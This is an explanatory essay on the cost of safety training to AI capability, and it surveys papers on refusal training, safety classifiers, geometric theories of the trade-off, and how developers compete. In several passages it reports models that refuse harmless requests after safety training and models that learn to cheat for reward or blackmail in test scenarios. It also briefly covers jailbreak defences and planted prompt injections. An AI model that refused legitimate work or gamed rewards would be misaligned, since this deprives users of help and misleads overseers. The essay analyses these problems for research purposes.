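Forgetting can also be partly undone after training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared many remedies and found that averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF was particularly effective. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4. Giving the older weights a larger share recovers more of the old abilities but loses more of the alignment. They got a better compromise by choosing a separate ratio for each part of the network, because the best balance differs between layers.

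### Larger losses in reasoning models

The encouraging results for large models did not hold for an early generation of open reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter models, all built on the same ordinary chat model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every response in DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning written by another model.

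The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
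| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Even brief safety training can greatly reduce a model's capability. About ten minutes of safety training with DirectRefusal on eight GPUs lowered s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original chat model had scored 40.8%, so safety training lowered the score by more than reasoning training had raised it.

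Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and capability seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results were mixed. LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy after training on SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek's model lost only one point on the same data, although it also gained little safety. SafeChain's responses came from a larger model in the same DeepSeek family, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar text harms accuracy less.

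### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in an example. The loss for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is 4.6 for a word the model gives a 1% chance and 0.7 for one it gives a 50% chance. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many improbable words, so its loss is high. Training on it changes the model's general writing and reasoning as well as its responses to harmful requests.

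In the DGR method, the model to be trained first restates each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. DGR discards restatements that are too long or that comment on the task, and uses the original text instead. The model then trains on the result as usual.

The DGR experiments used three safety datasets and a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

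| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, restated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the data recovered about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning on DirectRefusal, more than half on R1-ACT and a fifth on STAR-1. In a model with 32 billion parameters, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the restated version lowered it to 60.1%. Restating the data also sacrificed some safety. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the same model gave safe answers 82.0% of the time with the restated data, compared with 91.6% with the original.

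Xie and colleagues also varied the share of restated examples among 600 training examples. As the share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems became more like those it wrote before safety training. This supports their explanation, although restating a text may change its length and variety as well as its familiarity.

Combining restated data with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, gave the best result. Reasoning scores averaged 59.2%, slightly above the starting point, and 98.7% of answers were safe. It is hard to say how much the restated data contributed, because training with QLoRA on the original data, the comparison run, seems to have had almost no effect. Most scores in that run were identical to those of the model before training.

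### Correcting answers as the model writes them

Even restated examples are fixed texts, and a model that trains on them must learn every word, including the many that have nothing to do with safety. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, instead correct the answers that the model writes during training. Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the same model:

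1. The student copy receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher copy, whose weights never change, receives the same prompt with an added instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages a helpful answer.
3. At each point in the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
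4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The basic measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p_T and the student's p_S, added up over the answer:

$$\sum_t \sum_w p_T(w)\,\ln\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

Here t is the position in the answer and w is a possible next token. Suppose the answer to a harmful request can begin in only two ways. The student gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 1.15, so training changes the student substantially at this point. Where the two copies agree, the divergence is zero and training changes little. Fu and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was in the first ten tokens of an answer and had faded after about thirty.

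The method depends on a good instruction for the teacher. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In tests on three models, instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Reasoning average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
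| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% | 51.7% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% | 71.4% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% | 84.0% → 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% | 61.2% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% | 73.0% → 71.8% |

Reasoning scores fell by an average of 0.4 points across the five models. They fell by 3.5 points after ordinary training on safe answers the models had written themselves, and by 4.5 points when the answers came from a larger model.

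Despite the two gains in the table, scores on both mathematics tests fell in all five models, by as much as 11.6 points in the smallest. Qwen3-8B's average rose because its programming scores rose, from 82.9% to 93.3% on one test. Training on the larger model's answers raised that score almost as much, to 92.7%, without making the model safer. Reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly on such tests, so some of the improvement may come from less repetition rather than better programming.

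### Updates that leave other abilities alone

A developer can also restrict which changes safety training may make to the weights. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called NSPO. Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. Let the columns of K be the inputs that reach the layer during general tasks. If safety training adds a change Δ to the weights, the layer's outputs on those tasks become

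$$(W+\Delta)K = WK+\Delta K$$

They stay the same if ΔK = 0. Changes with this property lie in what mathematicians call the null space of K.

For example, suppose a neuron adds twice its first input to three times its second, and general tasks use only the first input. Safety training alone would raise the two weights by 0.4 and 0.5, which would change the neuron's output for an ordinary question with inputs (1, 0) from 2 to 2.4. NSPO removes the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. The output for the ordinary question stays at 2, while the output for a harmful request with inputs (1, 1) rises from 5 to 5.5.

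Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model to find the directions that general tasks use. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety prompts, with another model judging whether each answer was safe, and removed the part of each update that lay along those directions.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
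|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| Harder mathematics, MATH | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| Following instructions, AlpacaEval | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

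W-DOOR, an earlier safety method, made Qwen2.5 about equally safe on HarmBench but halved its MATH score to 37.2%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the method, even for the same model and a similar gain in safety. On Llama 3, each training step with NSPO took about 5% longer than in the same training without any restriction.

Niu and colleagues describe the protection of general abilities as proven, but the proof covers only the inputs in K, so it doesn't guarantee abilities that the 1,000 examples did not exercise. Real inputs also use almost every direction a little, so NSPO has to treat the least-used directions as if general tasks did not use them. With 2,000 examples instead of 500, the model kept more of its general ability but was less safe, because fewer directions remained for safety training. Young offers a geometric theory of this kind of trade-off in *What Is the Alignment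 Tax?* (2026).

### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

A model can score lower after safety training without having lost a skill. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. After safety training, it refuses 10 of the 100 and answers 80% of the other 90 correctly. Its score falls to 72%, although it knows as much chemistry as before. Someone who needed one of the 10 refused answers still loses out, and Leike counts the refusal of legitimate requests as a performance tax. But it is easier for a developer to correct unnecessary refusals than to teach the model a missing skill.

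The clearest case is Askell and colleagues' prompt, which lowered small models' programming scores. Because the prompt did not change the models' weights, removing it restored the scores completely.

A change in behaviour may also explain part of the large losses in reasoning models. After safety training, the models that Xie and colleagues tested relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question". Xie and colleagues say this habit is why the models' solutions to mathematics problems shared so few words with their earlier ones. If the models were using those phrases on harmless mathematics, some of the fall to 18.5% reflects misplaced caution, though the experiments do not show how much.

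A model can learn to refuse with very little training. Training on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and mainly learned to act on that. But the model also went from answering every question in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, to answering about half of them, whether it had trained on ten examples or 1,000. It answered 81.2% of the XSTest questions after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also includes examples of judging a request to be harmless, but only 43.8% after training on ten of that dataset's harmful examples.

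Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests without lowering its scores on reasoning tests. OPSA slightly raised Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score, but the model's refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from zero to 20.8%. NSPO's main tests did not include such a set, so its near-zero losses are weak evidence that it avoids wrongful refusals.

Bai and colleagues had already found why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in training. A reward model trained only on people's judgements of one quality did much worse than chance at predicting their judgements of the other, because the most helpful reply to a harmful request is often the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of judgement learned to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and larger models did this better.

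### Defences against deliberate misuse

Training a model to refuse plain harmful requests does not stop people who disguise them, and defences against disguised requests have drawbacks of their own. One defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks designed to defeat it. Searching for the most effective wording for an attack is slow because text changes only in whole tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) instead make small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. As with pixels, the gradient then shows directly which change does most harm, so this method takes far less computation than a search over words.

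One version of the method developed by Xhonneux and colleagues also trains on ordinary helpful conversations to limit the loss of usefulness. Across five models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, they report much greater resistance to attacks made of real text, with general usefulness largely intact. As in image classifiers, though, the training changes the same weights the model uses for everything else.

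A separate screening system avoids that risk. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users send to a model and another to check the model's answer as it is generated. Language models wrote the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The main model's weights don't change, so it loses no skill. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

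Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), reduces both the added computation and the refusal rate. A first check that takes little computation examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier, which takes more computation and reads the question and answer together. If the second check takes half as much computation as writing the answer, running it on every exchange adds 50% to the computation, while running it on one exchange in 50 adds 1%. The system also uses simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. The complete system needed about 40 times less computation than running the second classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

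## Must safety compete with performance?

Safety training has sharply lowered some language models' reasoning scores and left others almost unchanged. One argument, which starts from image classifiers, implies that some loss is inevitable and that competition will make it dangerous:

1. Making an image classifier robust lowers its accuracy.
2. The safety properties that people want from AI systems resemble robustness.
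3. Making an AI system safe therefore lowers its capability.
4. Developers compete on capability, so they will neglect safety.

The argument's starting point is broadly true of current image classifiers, although the loss in performance depends on the perturbation budget, and extra data can reduce it. The later steps of the argument are weaker.

### How far does safety resemble robustness?

A robust image classifier can lose accuracy because it ignores useful but fragile patterns. By contrast, a model that learns to follow people's intentions uses more information about what they want. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even though InstructGPT scored lower on several benchmarks, so a lower score does not always mean a worse model for the user.

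The comparison works better for resistance to deliberate attacks. An AI agent that reads web pages must ignore instructions that an attacker has planted there. Planted instructions rarely reveal what the user wants, so ignoring them reduces the agent's performance very little. Ignoring every instruction it reads would reduce performance more, because users sometimes want the agent to follow a recipe or fill in a form. As with images, the loss depends on how much useful information the model gives up.

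Some safety properties are constraints, and these can limit legitimate uses. For example, a model that refuses to explain how nerve agents work also withholds that knowledge from legitimate chemists. Other safety properties are skills. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

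The new model did better than the ordinary model on 44 of 53 alignment and health tests that were separate from its training, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. In one example, a user was about to stop taking a sedative and asked only for calming films. The ordinary model suggested some. The new model also warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, which is both safer and better advice.

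The gains came from what the training rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of the tests. A version trained without any health or science conversations still gave better health advice. These tests mostly measure conduct and judgement, so they cannot show whether the model lost any skill in areas such as mathematics.

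### Safety and capability as directions

Young has proposed a geometric theory that can describe both conflict and support. A language model represents text internally as a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes it more capable. Safety training can move the point by a distance of at most B, because such training usually penalises large departures from the original model. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest safety gain ΔS available with a capability change of ΔC is

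$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Suppose B is 1 and α is 60°. Moving straight in the safety direction gives a safety gain of 1 and changes capability by cos 60°, or 0.5. Young's "tax rate" is the square of that number, 0.25, so in this sense a quarter of the safety direction lies along capability. If training must leave capability unchanged, the largest safety gain is sin 60°, or about 0.87, which is 87% of the gain possible without that constraint.

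The remaining 13% would not reduce capability either, because the change of 0.5 is an increase. Safety reduces capability only when the angle exceeds 90°.

| Angle α | Tax rate | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

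At 0°, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off in which each gain in safety reduces capability by almost the same amount. That is true only at 180°. The tax rate is the same at both angles because it is a square, so it measures how closely safety and capability are related but not whether they conflict. Young also derives a "negative tax" for cases where a capability gain improves safety, but identifying those cases requires the sign of the number before it is squared.

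A developer with a limited budget may still have to choose whether to improve capability or safety more, even when the two directions support each other. If the directions are 60° apart, putting the whole budget into capability yields a capability gain of 1 and a safety gain of 0.5. Putting it all into safety reverses those numbers, so both properties improve either way.

### Which part of the tax shrinks with size?

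Young attributes one of the two parts of the tax rate to overlap between the tasks themselves. Persuasion and manipulation both require inferring what the reader believes, so a developer may be unable to remove one skill without weakening the other, however large the model is.

The other part of the tax comes from superposition, which makes the directions for unrelated abilities overlap by accident. If those directions are random, m unrelated abilities add an average of m/d to the tax rate in a model with d dimensions. Forty of them would add 1% in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.5% in one with 8,000. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to the dimensions, this part does not shrink. Random overlaps are as likely to help as to harm, so about half of this "tax" would not reduce performance.

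Researchers could test the theory by measuring the tax rate for each task in a family of models of different sizes. A rate that keeps falling as models grow would point to accidental overlap, and one that levels off would point to overlap in the task itself. Young ran no experiments and leaves this test to future work. Bai and colleagues found that only small models lost ability after RLHF. This fits accidental overlap, which shrinks as models grow, but it could also mean that large models forget less.

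The assumption of a separate safety direction is also in doubt. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions with the strongest effect on behaviour increased both usefulness and harmfulness, and that none was specific to safety. Young's theory also covers only average behaviour, not resistance to worst-case attacks, for which Young expects a higher tax. It therefore cannot justify extending the results from robust image classifiers to safety in general.

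### Do more capable models score as safer?

Comparing existing models can show which safety properties tend to accompany capability, but not what one model would lose in safety training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

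| Safety property and test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | +0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harmful acts in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
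| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

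The negative correlations have different causes. The weapons test gives a lower score to a model that knows more, so scores are bound to fall as general knowledge rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy and resistance to PGD attacks among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers. One would expect this if some of those models had given up more accuracy for robustness than others.

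A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of this work, objected that the correlations partly reflect developers' past choices. More capable models usually came out later and may have had more safety training. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation on the weapons test could become positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve. Another reader noted that a test can correlate strongly with capability even if scores hardly differ between models. In that case, targeted safety work might still improve scores much more than extra capability does.

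Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success on retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the two safety correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, but the uncertainty is too large to say that either relationship really changed.

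Small samples can also create an apparent trade-off. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave, but calls this evidence preliminary.

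Models with similar knowledge scores can differ greatly in safety. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking test and 57% on the jailbreak test. This suggests that a model's safety depends on how its developer trained it as well as on how capable it is, though the figures do not establish a cause.

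### When better reasoning brings misalignment

Capability training can also reduce safety directly. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on harmful requests and mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

| Model | Harmful answers, off → on | Mathematics accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 8.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 15.0% → 43.1% |
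| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 11.7% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 41.7% → 42.1% |

Reasoning made every model more likely to give harmful answers. Their reasoning often focused on how to carry out a request, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and left out the harm. But the last model gave almost twice as many harmful answers with hardly any gain in mathematics, so better reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase in harm. Zaremba and colleagues had usually found the opposite in OpenAI's models.

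Yan and colleagues also found that training eight models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions raised the rate of harmful answers by about five percentage points on average. Training the models to copy text from such problems had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that the models were learning lazy reasoning habits, such as trying to confirm a first guess or following only part of an instruction.

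To test this, they had another model rewrite a set of solutions, either adding these habits or removing them. All eight models gave harmful answers more often after training on solutions with the habits. After training on solutions without them, five models gave harmful answers less often than before the training. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers rose by 22.2 points with the habits and fell by 5.7 without them. Better training data can therefore sometimes remove the conflict, but Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose by 29.2 points even without the habits.

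Yan and colleagues argue that safety and reasoning compete for the same neurons. When they switched off the neurons most closely linked to refusals, harmful answers rose by 13.3 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by only 7.3 points. This is good evidence that the two abilities share neurons, but not that they have to conflict, since damaging those neurons made both worse. Young's tax rate likewise doesn't show whether two abilities conflict or support each other.

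### Who pays when a system is unsafe?

If a safety property reduces capability or costs money, competing developers are more likely to neglect it when the harm would fall mostly on people other than their customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. If $3 million of that harm would fall on customers, they have good reason to pay enough extra for the safer system that the developer can profit from adding the safeguard. If customers would bear only $200,000 and other people the rest, a rival can leave out the safeguard, charge less and attract those customers.

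Protection against prompt injection benefits the customer, because an attacker who takes over a browser agent can steal the customer's own files. Refusing to help with biological weapons mostly protects people who are not customers. Competition is therefore most likely to undermine the safety properties that protect outsiders.

Customers also need to be able to tell which system is safer. Published scores may not help them, so a developer who pays for a real improvement may get no credit for it. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Three safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently.

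The EA Forum entry on the alignment tax describes two responses from Paul Christiano. One is to reduce the tax, and the other is to persuade developers to accept it or help them coordinate so that they can. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* favours methods that make a system both safer and more profitable, since companies under pressure tend to treat any tax as an inefficiency. It adds that regulation can make unsafe methods more expensive, as pollution rules did in other industries. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also argues for safety properties that make a system more capable.

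### The cost of waiting

Delay can matter more to a developer than a small loss of performance. Suppose a new model would lead the market for four months before a rival overtakes it. A safeguard that wrongly blocks one request in 2,000 would hardly shorten that lead, but delaying the model's release for three months of extra safety work would cut it to one month.

Developers now face a choice between safety and performance with their strongest systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult to control in tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives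 will put profits before safety.

Mills traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which improves capability but can also teach models to cheat for a higher reward. Changing the rewards may help. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct only in health conversations, the model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though the model was still far from reliable.

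A developer cannot sell access to a model that is too dangerous to release, so better control would let the developer earn more from capability it already has. This gives developers a commercial reason to invest in safety, but a limited one, because they can still use an unreleased model internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

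A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, but a limit that delays every company equally need not change which one is ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised a proposal from the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Even if safety measures still reduced performance, a shared limit would reduce the pressure to neglect them, but only if developers could trust their rivals to keep to it.
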